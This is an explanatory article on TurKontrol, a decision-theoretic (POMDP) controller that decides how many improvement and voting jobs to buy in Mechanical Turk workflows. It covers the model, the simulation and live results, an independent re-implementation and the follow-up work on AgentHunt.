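# Mausam and Daniel Weld's decision-theoretic control of crowdsourcing workflows

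## Crowd work as a sequence of decisions: the problem and the model

Crowdsourcing means giving work to many unknown people through an open online call. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such work, a *requester* posts small jobs, such as transcribing a line of handwriting or saying whether a picture contains a lion. *Workers* pick the jobs they want and earn a few cents for each. The requester usually knows nothing about the person who takes a job, and workers differ widely in skill and care, so a single answer is hard to trust. Requesters therefore chain jobs into a *workflow*. For example, one worker writes a description of a picture, another tries to improve it, and several more vote on whether the new version is better.

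Every extra job costs money, so somebody has to decide how many votes and rounds of rewriting to buy. Between 2010 and 2013, University of Washington computer scientists Peng Dai, Mausam, Daniel Weld and later Christopher Lin treated this as a problem in decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Their program, TurKontrol, makes these decisions one at a time as answers come in.

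Mausam, who goes by a single name, completed a doctorate under Weld in 2007 and co-supervised Dai and Lin. Mausam is now a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, according to Mausam's curriculum vitae. Weld is professor emeritus at the University of Washington and chief scientist of Semantic Scholar at the Allen Institute, according to the University of Illinois iSchool's *Generative AI and the Future of Research Speaker Series* (2025). Dai worked on TurKontrol as a doctoral student.

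### TurKit's loop

The group set out to control a workflow from TurKit, a toolkit that Greg Little and colleagues built at MIT so that programmers could call on Mechanical Turk workers much as they would call a subroutine. In *TurKit* (2009), Little, Chilton and colleagues described a loop for improving a text. A worker tries to improve the current version, other workers vote on whether the new version is better, and the winner goes into another round until a stopping condition holds. They tried the loop on a passage of deliberately bad handwriting, paying five cents per attempt. The first version had question marks in place of several words, while the sixth had four wrong words.

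Voting can easily cost more than writing. In experiments on picture descriptions, reported in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues bought six writing jobs per picture at two cents each and five comparisons of five one-cent votes each, spending 12 cents on writing and 25 on voting. Their longer paper, *TurKit* (2010), contains the voting record for a photograph of lightning, in which the second version won four votes of five, the third won all five, and the fourth won only one. A requester watching those votes arrive might well have stopped buying votes early on the third version and spent the money elsewhere.

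TurKit leaves the voting rule to the programmer. In *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows*, Dai, Mausam and Weld (2010) used a thriftier rule as their main point of comparison. Under this rule, the requester buys two *ballots* (single votes on a two-way question), buys a third only if the first two disagree, and keeps running rounds until the allowance runs out. This is a *fixed policy*. Whether a third ballot is bought depends on the first two votes, but the policy does not account for who voted, how reliable that person has been, how good the text already is, or whether another round is likely to help. Dai and colleagues asked what it leaves open: how many rounds are best, how many ballots each round needs, and how the answers change when the workers are skilled or very error-prone.

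### The hidden state and the three actions

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of choosing actions in sequence when the decision maker cannot see the true state of the world. It has six parts, which Dai, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*, list as follows:

- a set of possible states;
- a set of actions;
- a set of observations that may follow an action;
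- a transition function, giving the probability that an action turns one state into another;
- an observation function, giving the probability of each observation in each state;
- a reward function, which also carries the costs.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Because the controller cannot observe the state directly, it keeps a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it after every observation. POMDPs are hard to solve because there are infinitely many belief states to plan for. Even with only two possible states, the probability of being in one of them can be any number between 0 and 1.

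In TurKontrol the hidden state is a pair of numbers, q and q′, which represent the quality of the old *artifact* (the thing being produced, here a picture description) and the quality of the new one. An artifact has quality q if an average diligent worker has probability 1 − q of improving it, so the scale runs from 0, where every such worker could improve it, to 1, where none could. Dai, Mausam and Weld (2011) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that an attempt to improve an artifact of quality 0.5 is as likely to make it worse as better.

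The definition turns quality, a vague word, into a probability that one could in principle measure by asking many workers to improve the same text and counting the successes. It also makes quality depend on the workers, so a description with a factual error that hardly any of them would notice can have a q close to 1.

The controller has three actions. It can post an *improvement job*, in which a worker tries to improve the current artifact. This changes the state by producing a new artifact, whose quality is drawn from a distribution that depends on the old artifact's quality and on the worker. It can post a ballot for workers to vote on which of the two artifacts is better, which adds information without changing either artifact. Or it can submit whichever artifact it estimates to be better and receive the reward. After an improvement and some voting, the artifact it keeps becomes the "old"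 one in the next round, and the controller's belief about that artifact's quality carries over.

### What a vote is worth as evidence

To learn from a ballot, the controller needs to know how likely a worker is to get it right. The model makes this depend on the question and on the worker. Two descriptions of nearly equal quality are hard to tell apart, so the difficulty d of a ballot is

d = 1 − |q − q′|^M

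where M is a constant that sets how quickly a question gets easier as the gap widens. A worker's accuracy a, the probability of a correct vote, is then

a = ½[1 + (1 − d)^γ]

Here γ is the worker's *error parameter*, and higher means more mistakes. On a question of difficulty 0.5, a worker with γ = 1 is right 75% of the time and one with γ = 4 about 53%. As d approaches 1 everybody is reduced to guessing, and as d approaches 0 everybody gets it right. (In the slides for Weld's 2013 talk, *Planning to Control Crowd‐Sourced Workflows*, the same letter stands for diligence and enters the formula as 1/γ, so there a higher value means a better worker.)

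Dai and colleagues chose this family of curves because it has the right limits and falls steadily between them. They did not derive it from observed votes, so whether real workers follow it has to be tested.

The model also needs difficulty because workers' votes are not independent given the true answer alone, even if the workers never talk to each other. One mistake suggests that the question is hard, and therefore that other mistakes are likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all yes-or-no questions are so easy that everyone answers correctly, and half are so hard that everyone guesses. A worker picked at random errs a quarter of the time. But if the first worker has erred, the question must be hard, so the second worker's chance of erring is a half. Once the difficulty is also given, the first worker's mistake gives no further information about the second worker's vote,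 and the votes are independent. A method that ignored difficulty would count agreement on hard questions as stronger evidence than it is.

With the accuracy formula in hand, Bayes' rule does the rest. The belief about q after one more vote is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability of that vote for each possible q:

f(q | all votes) ∝ P(new vote | q) · f(q | earlier votes)

The middle term comes from averaging over everything q′ might be. The same calculation with the roles exchanged updates q′.

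As a toy example, suppose each description is independently either poor (quality 0.3) or good (quality 0.7) with equal probability, and M and γ are both 1. A worker then votes for the new description with probability 0.7 if it is good and the old one is poor, 0.3 if the reverse is true, and 0.5 if they are equal. One vote for the new description raises the probability that it is good from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the probability that the old one is good from 0.5 to 0.4.

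The votes change the old description's rating as well as the new one's, even though nobody has edited the old text. Dai and colleagues explain that if a capable worker tried to improve a text and voters still prefer the original, the original was probably hard to improve, which is what high quality means. A unanimous vote for the new text suggests a large gap in quality between the two, and both ratings should reflect it.

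The 2010 paper defines the belief as a joint distribution over q and q′, but its formulas update a separate distribution for each. This is an approximation, because the votes make q and q′ dependent. In the toy case, the exact probability of "old poor, new good" after the vote is 0.35, while multiplying the two separate beliefs gives 0.36. The error is small after one vote, but nothing guarantees that it stays small over many votes.

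The controller also keeps a record of each worker. After a round of voting it works out the expected difficulty of the ballot from its beliefs about the two qualities, takes the answer it now believes as the correct one, and adjusts the error parameter of everyone who voted:

- after a correct vote, γ becomes γ − dδ;
- after a wrong vote, γ becomes γ + (1 − d)δ.

δ is a learning rate, which can shrink over time so that a worker's γ settles. A correct vote on a hard question reduces γ by a large amount, and a wrong vote on an easy one increases it by a large amount. Dai and colleagues offer this only as a simple strategy that "may work". On questions of difficulty 0.5 the two adjustments are the same size, so γ will drift downwards for any worker who is right more than half the time, as long as δ stays large. The "correct" answer is also only the controller's estimate, so a lone worker who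 is right against a mistaken majority has their γ increased. In 2013 Dai and colleagues suggested full Bayesian updates of the worker parameters as a more sophisticated alternative.

### Choosing the next action

The requester supplies a *utility* function, which converts quality into dollars. The value of stopping now is the expected utility of whichever artifact looks better under the controller's current beliefs. To value one more ballot, the controller computes how each of the two possible votes would change its beliefs, and the expected utility of the better artifact under those new beliefs. It then averages the two utilities, weighted by the probability of each vote, and subtracts the price of the ballot. It values an improvement job in a similar way, using the predicted quality of the new artifact and the price of the improvement.

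The choice between the artifacts has to come after the vote, but the equation printed in the 2010 paper averages over the votes first and then picks the better artifact. Taken literally, the equation would make every ballot a waste of money. The program did buy ballots, so the mistake is probably in the notation.

Choosing the option with the highest of these three values is called *one-step lookahead*. It takes little computation but considers only the next decision. To look further ahead, TurKontrol can list all sequences of up to l decisions and estimate what each would yield if it stopped at the end. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again using what it has learned. For l = 2, the candidates are to stop at once, to take one action (a ballot or an improvement) and stop, or to take any two of those actions. The group also tried other planning algorithms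 in simulation and settled on this one.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how short-sighted planning does worse. The task is a yes/no question with no artifacts to improve, a simpler case to which Dai and colleagues apply the same approach. Both answers start equally likely, the difficulty is known to be 0.5, and every worker has γ = 1, so each vote is right with probability 0.75. Each vote costs 1, and a wrong final answer carries a penalty of 100. The first vote is "yes".

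The probability of "yes" is now 0.75, so stopping carries an expected loss of 25. Suppose the controller buys exactly one more vote. If it is another "yes", which has probability 0.625, the probability that "yes" is correct rises to 0.9. If it is a "no", the two votes cancel and the odds return to even. Submitting "yes" is at least as good as submitting "no" in both cases, so the extra vote doesn't improve the decision and the expected loss stays at 25. The price of the vote brings the total to 26, so one-step lookahead stops.

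Two more votes can help, because two "no" votes would overturn the first "yes". The chance of a wrong answer drops to about 15.6%, and adding the price of the two votes brings the total to 17.6. The table extends this calculation, leaving out the price of the first vote, which the requester has already paid.

| Plan after the first "yes" | Expected further votes | Expected loss from error | Total |
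|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Buy one more, then stop | 1 | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| Buy two more, then stop | 2 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Buy a second; buy a third only if the two disagree | 1.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Vote until one answer leads by two | 2.2 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| Vote until one answer leads by four | 6.8 | 1.2 | 8.0 |

The fourth plan is TurKit's rule, which does quite well against a controller that looks only one step ahead. The fifth is equivalent to two-step lookahead that replans after every vote. It stops buying votes once an answer leads by two, because two more could at worst produce a tie. The last is the best possible policy for these numbers. With votes this cheap and errors penalized this heavily, even two-step lookahead falls well short of it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that no finite lookahead is guaranteed to be close to optimal, because the best plan may begin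 with moves that look poor over any short horizon.

The example simplifies the real problem by assuming that the question's difficulty is known. If the controller had to infer the difficulty, a "yes" followed by a "no" would be some evidence that the question is hard. The controller would then expect every later vote to be less informative, and might stop requesting votes sooner.

### What the model takes for granted

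The model assumes that workers answer as well as they can and do not collude. The first assumption is built into the accuracy formula, which never gives a value below one half. No values of γ and d can therefore represent a worker who answers wrongly on purpose or a question that misleads most honest people. On a misleading question, each additional wrong vote raises the probability the controller assigns to the wrong answer.

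The controller also treats every future worker as average. On Mechanical Turk, the requester generally cannot choose who takes a job, so when the controller looks ahead, it assumes the next voter has the mean error parameter, γ, of the known workers. Once the vote is in and the voter is identified, it uses that person's own record. Using the mean slightly underestimates accuracy, because a worker with average γ is less accurate than workers are on average. If half the workers had γ = 0 and half had γ = 2, their average accuracy on a question of difficulty 0.5 would be about 81%, but the controller would assume 75%.

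In 2013, Dai and colleagues listed several further simplifications as limitations. Prices are fixed inputs, so the controller cannot offer more for faster or better work. The model assumes that workers do not tire during a session or work better at some hours than others, although the running record of γ would pick up slow changes. The model also values each description or label on its own, so utility is additive across tasks. This suits a catalogue of picture descriptions reasonably well, but it is less suitable when the labels will train a machine-learning classifier, because the value of another label then depends on the labels already collected.

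The model's error parameters and the effect of an improvement job could be estimated from real people's work, and the group later did this. The requester has to supply the utility function by stating in dollars how much more a description of quality 0.8 is worth than one of quality 0.6, and few requesters have had to think about their work that way.

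## What simulations showed, and an independent re-implementation

In their first experiments the group supplied the utility function themselves, and the workers too. Dai and colleagues tested TurKontrol in 2010 entirely in simulation. A perfect artifact was worth 1,000, a worthless one 0, and the curve between them was

U(q) = 1000 · (e^q − 1)/(e − 1)

The curve steepens as quality rises, so raising quality from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 136, twice as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. An improvement job cost three times as much as a ballot, because voting takes less time. Each trial began with a text of quality 0.1 on average and drew on a pool of 1,000 simulated workers whose error parameters varied around a chosen mean. Dai and colleagues halved each worker's γ for ballots, since judging is easier than writing. They ran 10,000 trials per setting.

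The simulation also needs a rule for what an editor does to a text. The new version's quality is random, with mean

μ = q + ½[(1 − q)(a − ½) + q(a − 1)]

where a is the worker's accuracy on a question whose difficulty equals q, the quality of the old text. For a worker with γ = 1 this simplifies to μ = 0.25 + 0.5q. On average such a worker lifts a text of quality 0.1 to 0.3, leaves a text of quality 0.5 where it was, and drags one of quality 0.8 down to 0.65. Late in a run, then, many edits do harm, and the controller needs votes to catch the ones that help.

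### How far ahead to plan

Dai and colleagues tested lookahead depths of one to four steps at three price levels, with an average γ of 1. Two steps always did better than one, and three and four steps gave nearly the same results. At the highest prices, where a run ends after a few rounds, looking ahead more than two steps made almost no difference. Each extra step multiplies the computation by about ten, so they used two-step lookahead for the rest of the simulations.

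In 2013 Dai and colleagues described three-step lookahead as close to optimal. The overlap between three and four steps is weak evidence for that. In the earlier yes/no example, looking three, four or five steps ahead produces the same behaviour as looking two, yet all fall well short of the best policy. The lookahead only compares sequences fixed in advance, such as "buy three votes, then stop", so it leaves out the value of being able to stop early if the next votes agree. Nobody computed the true optimum for the picture-description simulations, so whether they have a similar gap is unknown.

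The group compared lookahead with two other planners. One was a discretised POMDP solver, which summarises the belief about each of the two artifacts by a mean and a standard deviation, divides the ranges of those four numbers into small intervals, and solves the resulting finite problem exactly.

| Price of an improvement / a ballot | Two-step lookahead | Discretised solver, finest grid |
|---|---|---|
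| 30 / 10 | 264.9 | 254.0 |
| 3 / 1 | 445.7 | 367.7 |
| 0.3 / 0.1 | 466.8 | 387.4 |

The lookahead column gives averages over simulated runs, while the solver column gives the values the solver computed for its own simplified problem. Its policy might do better or worse than that when run. Using finer intervals, which increased the number of states from 3,577 to 809,420, raised the solver's value at the lowest prices only from 382.1 to 387.4. The next refinement ran out of memory. Dai and colleagues concluded that most of the error came from summarizing a whole distribution with two numbers, but they were careful not to conclude that POMDP solvers in general are unsuited to the problem.

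The other planner was UCT, a tree search that had succeeded at Go. It runs many random trials from the current position, favouring actions that have done well so far but adding a bonus for those it has seldom tried. At the two lower price levels, UCT overtook two-step lookahead within 10,000 trials, but at the highest prices it fell short. It never caught up with three-step lookahead, even after 500,000 trials. (The 2010 paper showed only the middle price level and described the others as very similar, but the fuller 2013 results contradict this for the highest prices.) Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *A Programming Language With a POMDP Inside*, later tried a UCT-based solver in a general system for controlling workflows, but replaced it after finding that its values could take an "extraordinary amount of time to converge".

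To make UCT manageable, Dai and colleagues had it ignore who did each job. They tested how this affected utility by running two-step lookahead with and without worker identities, in the two settings they expected to favour the full version most. Including identities raised utility by 4.5% in one setting and 3.7% in the other. Tracking each worker's γ takes up a good part of the model but added rather little in these simulations, so most of the benefit has to come from tracking the artifacts and the votes.

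Short lookahead works less well on tasks that need dozens of votes. Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, studied Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies and each galaxy receives an average of 44 votes. They argue that a planner that values one observation at a time stops too early when each observation is weak evidence, and that even modest lookahead quickly requires too much computation. TurKontrol's runs at high prices were short enough to avoid this problem.

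### Comparison with fixed policies

In the comparison with TurKit, each improvement cost 30 and each ballot cost 10, and TurKit's fixed policy had an allowance of 400 to spend. TurKontrol earned more net utility than TurKit at every level of worker error, and the differences were statistically significant.

TurKit's policy is an easy baseline to beat. Each round has two or three ballots and costs 50 or 60, so the policy spends 400 on about seven rounds, whether or not they are worth the money. It then needs a final quality of about 0.52 to break even. TurKontrol can stop at any point, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that TurKit lost partly because it ran more rounds than it needed.

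Their other baseline is fairer. They ran TurKontrol, rounded its average numbers of rounds and ballots to whole numbers, and used those as a fixed policy. This policy benefits from all of TurKontrol's information about prices and typical workers, but cannot react to the votes. TurKontrol's largest lead over it was 19.7%, at an average γ of 2. When Dai and colleagues made voters as error-prone as improvers, all three policies earned less, and the largest lead rose to 25%, at γ = 1. In that version, the lead was statistically significant only for γ below 2.

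In the original comparison, TurKontrol lost its lead when workers performed very poorly (γ = 4). In that case it followed a nearly fixed plan, presumably because votes carried too little information to change its decisions.

Even these figures probably overstate the benefit of responding to votes. Rounding averages to whole numbers may not give the best fixed policy, and a better one would narrow the gap. Dai and colleagues attribute the lead to better use of ballots, with more in late rounds, when edits are more likely to make the text worse. But a requester could schedule this in advance, with perhaps one ballot in early rounds and four in later ones, without tracking beliefs. The comparison did not include such a schedule, so it does not show how much of the lead came from responding to votes rather than from a better schedule.

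### Simulated yes/no voting

A simpler set of simulations, published in 2013, does isolate the value of responding to votes. The task was again a single yes/no question, but its difficulty was unknown. Dai and colleagues let difficulty take eleven values, which, with two possible answers, gave 22 states, few enough for a standard POMDP solver. Each vote cost 1, and a wrong answer carried a penalty of 10, 100 or 1,000. They compared the controller with a majority-vote baseline that used at least as many votes on average. The controller's advantage in net utility grew with the penalty.

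They then fixed the difficulty at nine levels in turn and set the penalty at 1,000. The controller had no information about individual workers, and majority voting received up to one ballot more than the controller used on average. The controller was at least as accurate as majority voting at every level. It reduced errors most on questions of medium difficulty and only slightly on very easy and very hard ones.

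The accuracy formula shows why. Take workers with γ = 1 and suppose that three of them vote:

- At difficulty 0.1, each worker is right 95% of the time. All three agree in 86% of cases, and there is hardly anything left to decide.
- At difficulty 0.9, each is right 55% of the time. Even three matching votes are right only 65% of the time, so extra ballots buy little.
- At difficulty 0.5, each is right 75% of the time. The three agree in 44% of cases, and are then right 96% of the time. In the other 56% they split two to one, and the majority is right only 75% of the time.

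In the middle case, a fixed plan spends the same amount on both groups of questions. An adaptive controller can stop early on questions where workers agree unanimously and spend the savings on those where they are split.

Later theory supports this result. In *On the efficiency of data collection for crowdsourced classification*, Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings proved that policies which send the next vote to the most uncertain question have better error guarantees than a fixed number of votes per question. In their synthetic tests, error fell exponentially with the number of votes, and the adaptive policy's rate was about 1.9 times the fixed policy's, so it needed roughly half the votes for the same accuracy. Unlike in TurKontrol's setting, all questions shared one budget and were equally hard, so the finding also shows that adapting helps even when questions differ only in the votes they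 happen to receive.

### What simulated workers leave untested

In all of the group's simulations, the workers obey largely the same equations that the controller uses to interpret them. Simulated voters follow the accuracy curve exactly, a ballot is exactly as hard as the difficulty formula implies, and nobody misreads the instructions or clicks at random to collect the money. The results therefore show that TurKontrol plans well if its model of workers is right, but not whether the model is right or how much worse TurKontrol does when the model is wrong. Statistical significance over 10,000 trials rules out luck in the simulator's random draws, but it is not evidence that real workers resemble simulated ones.

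One part of the simulator, its model of how edits change quality, turned out to be reasonable. When the group later fitted a line to real workers' edits, they got an average new quality of 0.35 + 0.34q, against 0.25 + 0.5q for a simulated worker with γ = 1. On both lines, the average edit stops helping when q is near 0.5. In 2010 the model was still a guess, and Dai and colleagues ended the paper by listing tests on Mechanical Turk among the necessary next steps.

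### TurKPF: the same controller, rebuilt

In *TURKPF*, Petuchowski and Lease (2014) of the University of Texas at Austin independently rebuilt the controller from the published equations, although they thank Mausam, Dai and Lin for feedback. They could not obtain the data the original group used to learn its parameters, so they used default settings and simulated workers of their own.

Their version represents beliefs with a *particle filter*, which stores a list of guesses about an artifact's quality, called particles, instead of a probability curve. Many particles between 0.5 and 0.6 mean that the quality is probably in that range. When a worker edits the text, the program uses TurKontrol's improvement formula to move every particle to a new random position. When a worker votes, the program weights each particle by how likely the vote would be if that guess were correct. It then draws a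 new list in which heavily weighted particles tend to appear several times and lightly weighted ones tend to drop out. After a vote for the new text, for example, most of the very low guesses about its quality disappear.

TurKPF chose each action in much less than a second, which is negligible compared with the time a person takes to find and finish a job. It also needed surprisingly few particles. As their number increased from 6 to 7,180, the trend in net utility rose only from about 400 to 480, and individual runs varied by much more than that.

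The re-implementation broadly behaved like the original. Net utility fell as the simulated workers became more error-prone, though less steeply than in 2010. Petuchowski and Lease kept the controller's initial estimate of worker error fixed as they varied the actual error, so the test also shows some tolerance for a wrong starting assumption. The program bought fewer improvements when their price rose. A larger budget helped only up to the point where the program would submit before the money ran out.

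Lookahead was the exception, because Petuchowski and Lease found no clear relation between its depth and net utility, even though deeper lookahead changed which actions the program took. They could not explain the difference from the 2010 results. Their simulated editor may have contributed, since it averages three random draws where the controller's model expects one. Averaging makes edits more consistent, which leaves fewer bad ones for voters to catch and so reduces the benefit of planning votes ahead. This is a conjecture that only a rerun with matched settings could test. Until then, only the original group's simulations support the advantage of deeper lookahead in this workflow.

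Petuchowski and Lease also ran the program once without letting it submit until it had spent its whole budget. When it would first have stopped, it held a text worth 461. It continued, a later vote led it to choose a worse version, and it finished with a text worth 409, before subtracting the cost of the extra jobs. This single run illustrates how a policy that must spend its whole budget can lose quality as well as money.

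They end with criticisms of the model itself. By their calculation, a text of quality 0.5 has an expected quality of 0.6 after an edit, which conflicts with the definition of quality, since an average worker should have an even chance of improving that text. But the formula gives 0.6 only for a very accurate worker, with γ around 0.15. At γ = 1, it gives an expected quality of exactly 0.5 and an even chance of improvement.

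Their other objections apply more generally. Under the formula, workers often make a good text worse, whereas a real person who cannot improve a text would probably return it almost unchanged. The program also treats a run of votes for the new version as evidence that the text is now excellent and ready to submit, when a large improvement could equally be a sign that more improvements are possible. Petuchowski and Lease suggested using votes to update the improvement model as well as the quality estimates. They considered TurKPF unfit for real use until someone had learned its parameters from real workers and connected it to Mechanical Turk.

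## What live experiments on Mechanical Turk showed

In 2011 Dai and others in the original group estimated the parameters of TurKontrol's model from paid work on Mechanical Turk, then let the program control live jobs there. The task was to describe pictures in English. The group began with voting, the simpler of the two jobs to model.

### Learning how reliable each voter is

Dai and colleagues took 20 pairs of picture descriptions and asked 50 workers which description in each pair was better. They removed five spammers by hand, leaving 45 votes on every pair. The data cost $4.50. Three computer scientists agreed on the right answer for each pair and on its difficulty.

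With answers and difficulties fixed, the only unknowns in the accuracy formula are the workers' error parameters, γ. The program gives each worker the γ that makes that worker's votes most probable. If a worker gets 15 of 20 ballots right, all of difficulty 0.5, the best fit is γ = 1, which produces 75% accuracy. A perfect record gives γ = 0. For a worker who is wrong more often than right, γ grows without limit, because the formula never gives an accuracy below one half.

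To test the estimates, the group learned γ from 16 pairs and used it to predict the better description in the other four, rotating until every pair had had its turn. With all 45 votes, the model was right 80% of the time, and so was a simple majority vote. Both methods stumbled on the same four ballots, where most workers disagreed with the experts. The model cannot represent such misleading questions, so buying more votes would not have helped. (On a matter of taste such as which description is better, the experts may not have been right either.)

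Dai and colleagues also report that the model's confidence in its answers was higher, at 82.2% against 63.6% for majority voting. The majority-voting figure is a share of the votes, not a probability of being right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a split of 29 to 16, or 64%, implies odds of nearly 200 to 1 that the majority is right.

The model was more accurate than majority voting when votes were scarce. The group drew 50,000 random samples of 3 to 11 votes per pair and found that the model with 5 votes was about as accurate as a majority vote of 11. With 11 votes, the model reached 79.3% accuracy, almost the ceiling. In a 2013 talk, Weld summarised this as a 50% cost reduction.

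That saving depends on having information about the voters. In this test, the model had each worker's record on 16 ballots with expert answers, while majority voting used no such information. When the controller has no record of any voter, it gives them all the same average γ. If both answers also start equally likely, it picks the one with more votes, just as majority voting does, though the model can still help decide when to stop buying votes. The samples also reuse about 900 votes on 20 pairs, so the reported significance (p < 0.01) is weak evidence of how the method would do on other questions.

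Because expert answers are expensive, in 2013 Dai and colleagues also tried expectation–maximisation, which can work without them. It starts from rough values for the workers' error parameters and the questions' difficulties, uses them to calculate how probable each answer is, refits the parameters to those probabilities, and repeats. Dai and colleagues still used the expert-labelled data to set the starting values, which were averages from that data. With few votes, the method was more accurate than majority voting but less accurate than learning from expert answers.

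### Measuring quality and the effect of an edit

To learn what an improvement job does, the group first had to measure quality. They compared three methods on ten descriptions. The first followed the definition literally. In this method, 22 workers tried to improve each description, others voted on every attempt, and the share of attempts that failed was the description's quality. With five votes per attempt, this would take 132 jobs per description. In the second method, one computer scientist estimated quality to the nearest tenth. In the third, ten workers read the definition and some examples, then gave scores from 0 to 10, at a cent each.

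All three methods picked the same best and worst descriptions. The crowd's average scores differed from the literal measurement by about 0.1 on average, and the correlation across the ten published pairs is 0.848. The crowd scores also covered a narrower range, from 0.12 to 0.63, compared with 0.05 to 0.74 for the literal measurement. Dai and colleagues judged the crowd scores good enough and used them from then on.

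They then paid ten workers to improve ten descriptions each and had the results scored, for $16.50 in all. For each worker, they fitted a straight line predicting the quality of the new text from that of the old one. They fitted another line to the averages over all ten workers, to use for workers they had no data on. This line, the 0.35 + 0.34q mentioned earlier, explains 82% of the variation. But it was fitted to only ten points, each an average over ten people, and a single edit is much harder to predict.

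The controller also needs an estimate of how widely results scatter around the line. The group tried three distributions, fitting each to nine descriptions and checking how well it predicted the tenth. A beta distribution worked best for known workers, and a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1 worked best for unknown ones. A triangular distribution did worst, probably because it puts too little weight near the average.

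### The test on 40 pictures

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues used both TurKontrol and TurKit's fixed policy to describe 40 new pictures, with identical job pages. There were 655 workers, 57 of whom worked under both policies. An improvement cost five cents and a ballot one cent, and the utility function was $25 times quality. TurKontrol looked three steps ahead. It averaged 6.25 rounds per picture and 2.32 ballots per round, and spent about 46 cents per picture.

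TurKit needed 6.47 rounds to spend the same amount. Since it can't run a fraction of a round, the group ran it with six rounds and with seven and took a weighted average.

| | TurKontrol | TurKit, equal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.12 |

TurKontrol's gain in quality over TurKit is statistically significant (p < 0.01), and it is still significant when TurKit runs the full seven rounds (p < 0.05). If the 40 descriptions on each side are treated as independent samples, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.02 to 0.12. By the definition of quality, about 33% of average workers could still have improved TurKontrol's description, compared with 40% for TurKit's. TurKit also produced the two worst descriptions, both with quality below 0.3.

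One picture shows the actor Gene Hackman in a scene from *The Conversation*. TurKontrol's final text says the character secretly records people and is looking at a tape recorder hidden in a toolbox. TurKit's text describes a man wondering how to repair a hotel toilet. Both policies bought six improvements, and TurKontrol bought 14 ballots to TurKit's 13. Dai and colleagues think TurKit kept the wrong version in round six, based on three votes. TurKontrol had collected six votes at the same stage, all in agreement.

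TurKit bought about 2.45 ballots in every round, while TurKontrol bought none in the first two rounds and then more and more as the text improved. According to Dai and colleagues, no human expert had predicted TurKontrol's pattern.

On the fitted line, an average edit raises a text's quality from 0.1 to 0.38, a second raises it to 0.48, and a third only to 0.51. Early edits are so likely to improve the text that checking them is mostly a waste of money. Since the line levels off at about 0.53, any higher average has to come from votes that reject bad edits. By round eight, however, improvements were so rare that TurKontrol often accepted a single vote against the new version.

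As with the simulated gains, part of the difference may come from this schedule alone, which a requester could copy without a POMDP. The live test also used only TurKit's rule for comparison, without the tuned fixed policy from the simulations.

Two observations by Dai and colleagues suggest that reacting to individual votes also helped. Of the seven pictures that TurKontrol finished in only five rounds, six ended up with better descriptions than TurKit's, which suggests that it recognised good texts. But TurKontrol did better on most of the 40 pictures, so six out of seven is not very surprising. They also saw one instance in which TurKontrol accepted a first vote because the voter had a good record.

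Mechanical Turk workers wrote the descriptions, voted on them and scored them, and no expert checked the 40 final results. If these workers share a preference for long descriptions, for example, longer ones would score higher. On the other hand, crowd scores bunch together, so the real difference could be larger than 0.07.

Automatic rules against spam may also have influenced what workers did. The group rejected votes and scores that came back too fast for an honest judgement, and improvements that were identical to the original. Petuchowski and Lease expected people who cannot improve a text to leave it almost alone, but the rule against unchanged text gave even honest workers a reason to tinker with a good description.

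The experiments give good evidence that TurKontrol beat TurKit's rule on this task at these prices. They covered only one writing task and one rival policy, so they support little more than that, although Dai and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the work "conclusively demonstrates" the benefits of decision-theoretic control.

### The 28.7% figure

To make the 0.07 gain easier to interpret, the group also gave TurKit more rounds until its average quality matched TurKontrol's. TurKit needed 8.76 rounds, compared with 6.25 for TurKontrol. Both the 2011 and 2013 papers conclude that TurKit spent "28.7% more money" for the same quality.

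The published numbers do not support that wording. Going from 6.25 rounds to 8.76 is an increase of 40%, while TurKontrol used 28.7% fewer rounds (1 − 6.25/8.76). The group probably calculated a saving and reported it as an increase. This is inferred from the published averages, since the papers do not show the calculation.

The number of rounds doesn't exactly track cost, because the two policies buy different numbers of votes. TurKit's spending matched TurKontrol's at 6.47 rounds. If TurKit's cost grows in proportion to rounds, 8.76 rounds would cost about 35% more than TurKontrol, which means TurKontrol saved about 26%.

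Later statements mostly describe a saving, which is closer to the truth. Weld, Mausam and Dai wrote in *Human Intelligence Needs Artificial Intelligence* that this form of control can save "as much as 28% of the cost". The introduction to the 2013 paper gives "30% cost savings", although the original wording appears later in the paper. Slides for the University of Washington's *Crowdsourcing* (2012) course still gave the figure as 28.7% more money, while Weld gave it as "30% less labor" in a 2015 talk. All of these figures come from the same 40 pictures. If the "more money" wording was a mistake, it understated the result, because spending 28.7% more would correspond to a saving of only 22%.

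The utility function values each unit of quality at $25. TurKit's extra rounds cost about 16 cents per picture and raised quality by 0.07, a gain worth $1.75. A requester who valued quality that highly should have bought those rounds, but holding TurKit to TurKontrol's budget excluded them. At equal quality, TurKontrol saves only about 16 cents on a description worth $16.75. TurKontrol may also have stopped too early, but nobody ran it longer to find out.

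### AgentHunt: switching between workflows

TurKontrol can buy more votes on a hard question, but it always uses the same task design. *Dynamically Switching between Synergistic Workflows for Crowdsourcing* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2012) described AgentHunt, a controller that can also switch designs. Requesters usually try several designs for a job and then use the one that does best on average for every question, even though it may be a poor design for a particular question.

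In AgentHunt's model, each question has a separate difficulty for every workflow, and each worker has a separate error parameter, γ, for every workflow. Suppose workers with γ = 1 face a question whose difficulty is 0.9 in one workflow and 0.2 in another. A vote is right 55% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. It takes a lead of eleven votes in the first workflow to match the evidence from one vote in the second. The difficulties are unknown in advance, but a run of split votes suggests that the current workflow is hard and that another may be worth trying. Switching helps less if questions that are hard in one workflow tend to be hard in the others, so the controller starts with an estimate of how the difficulties are related.

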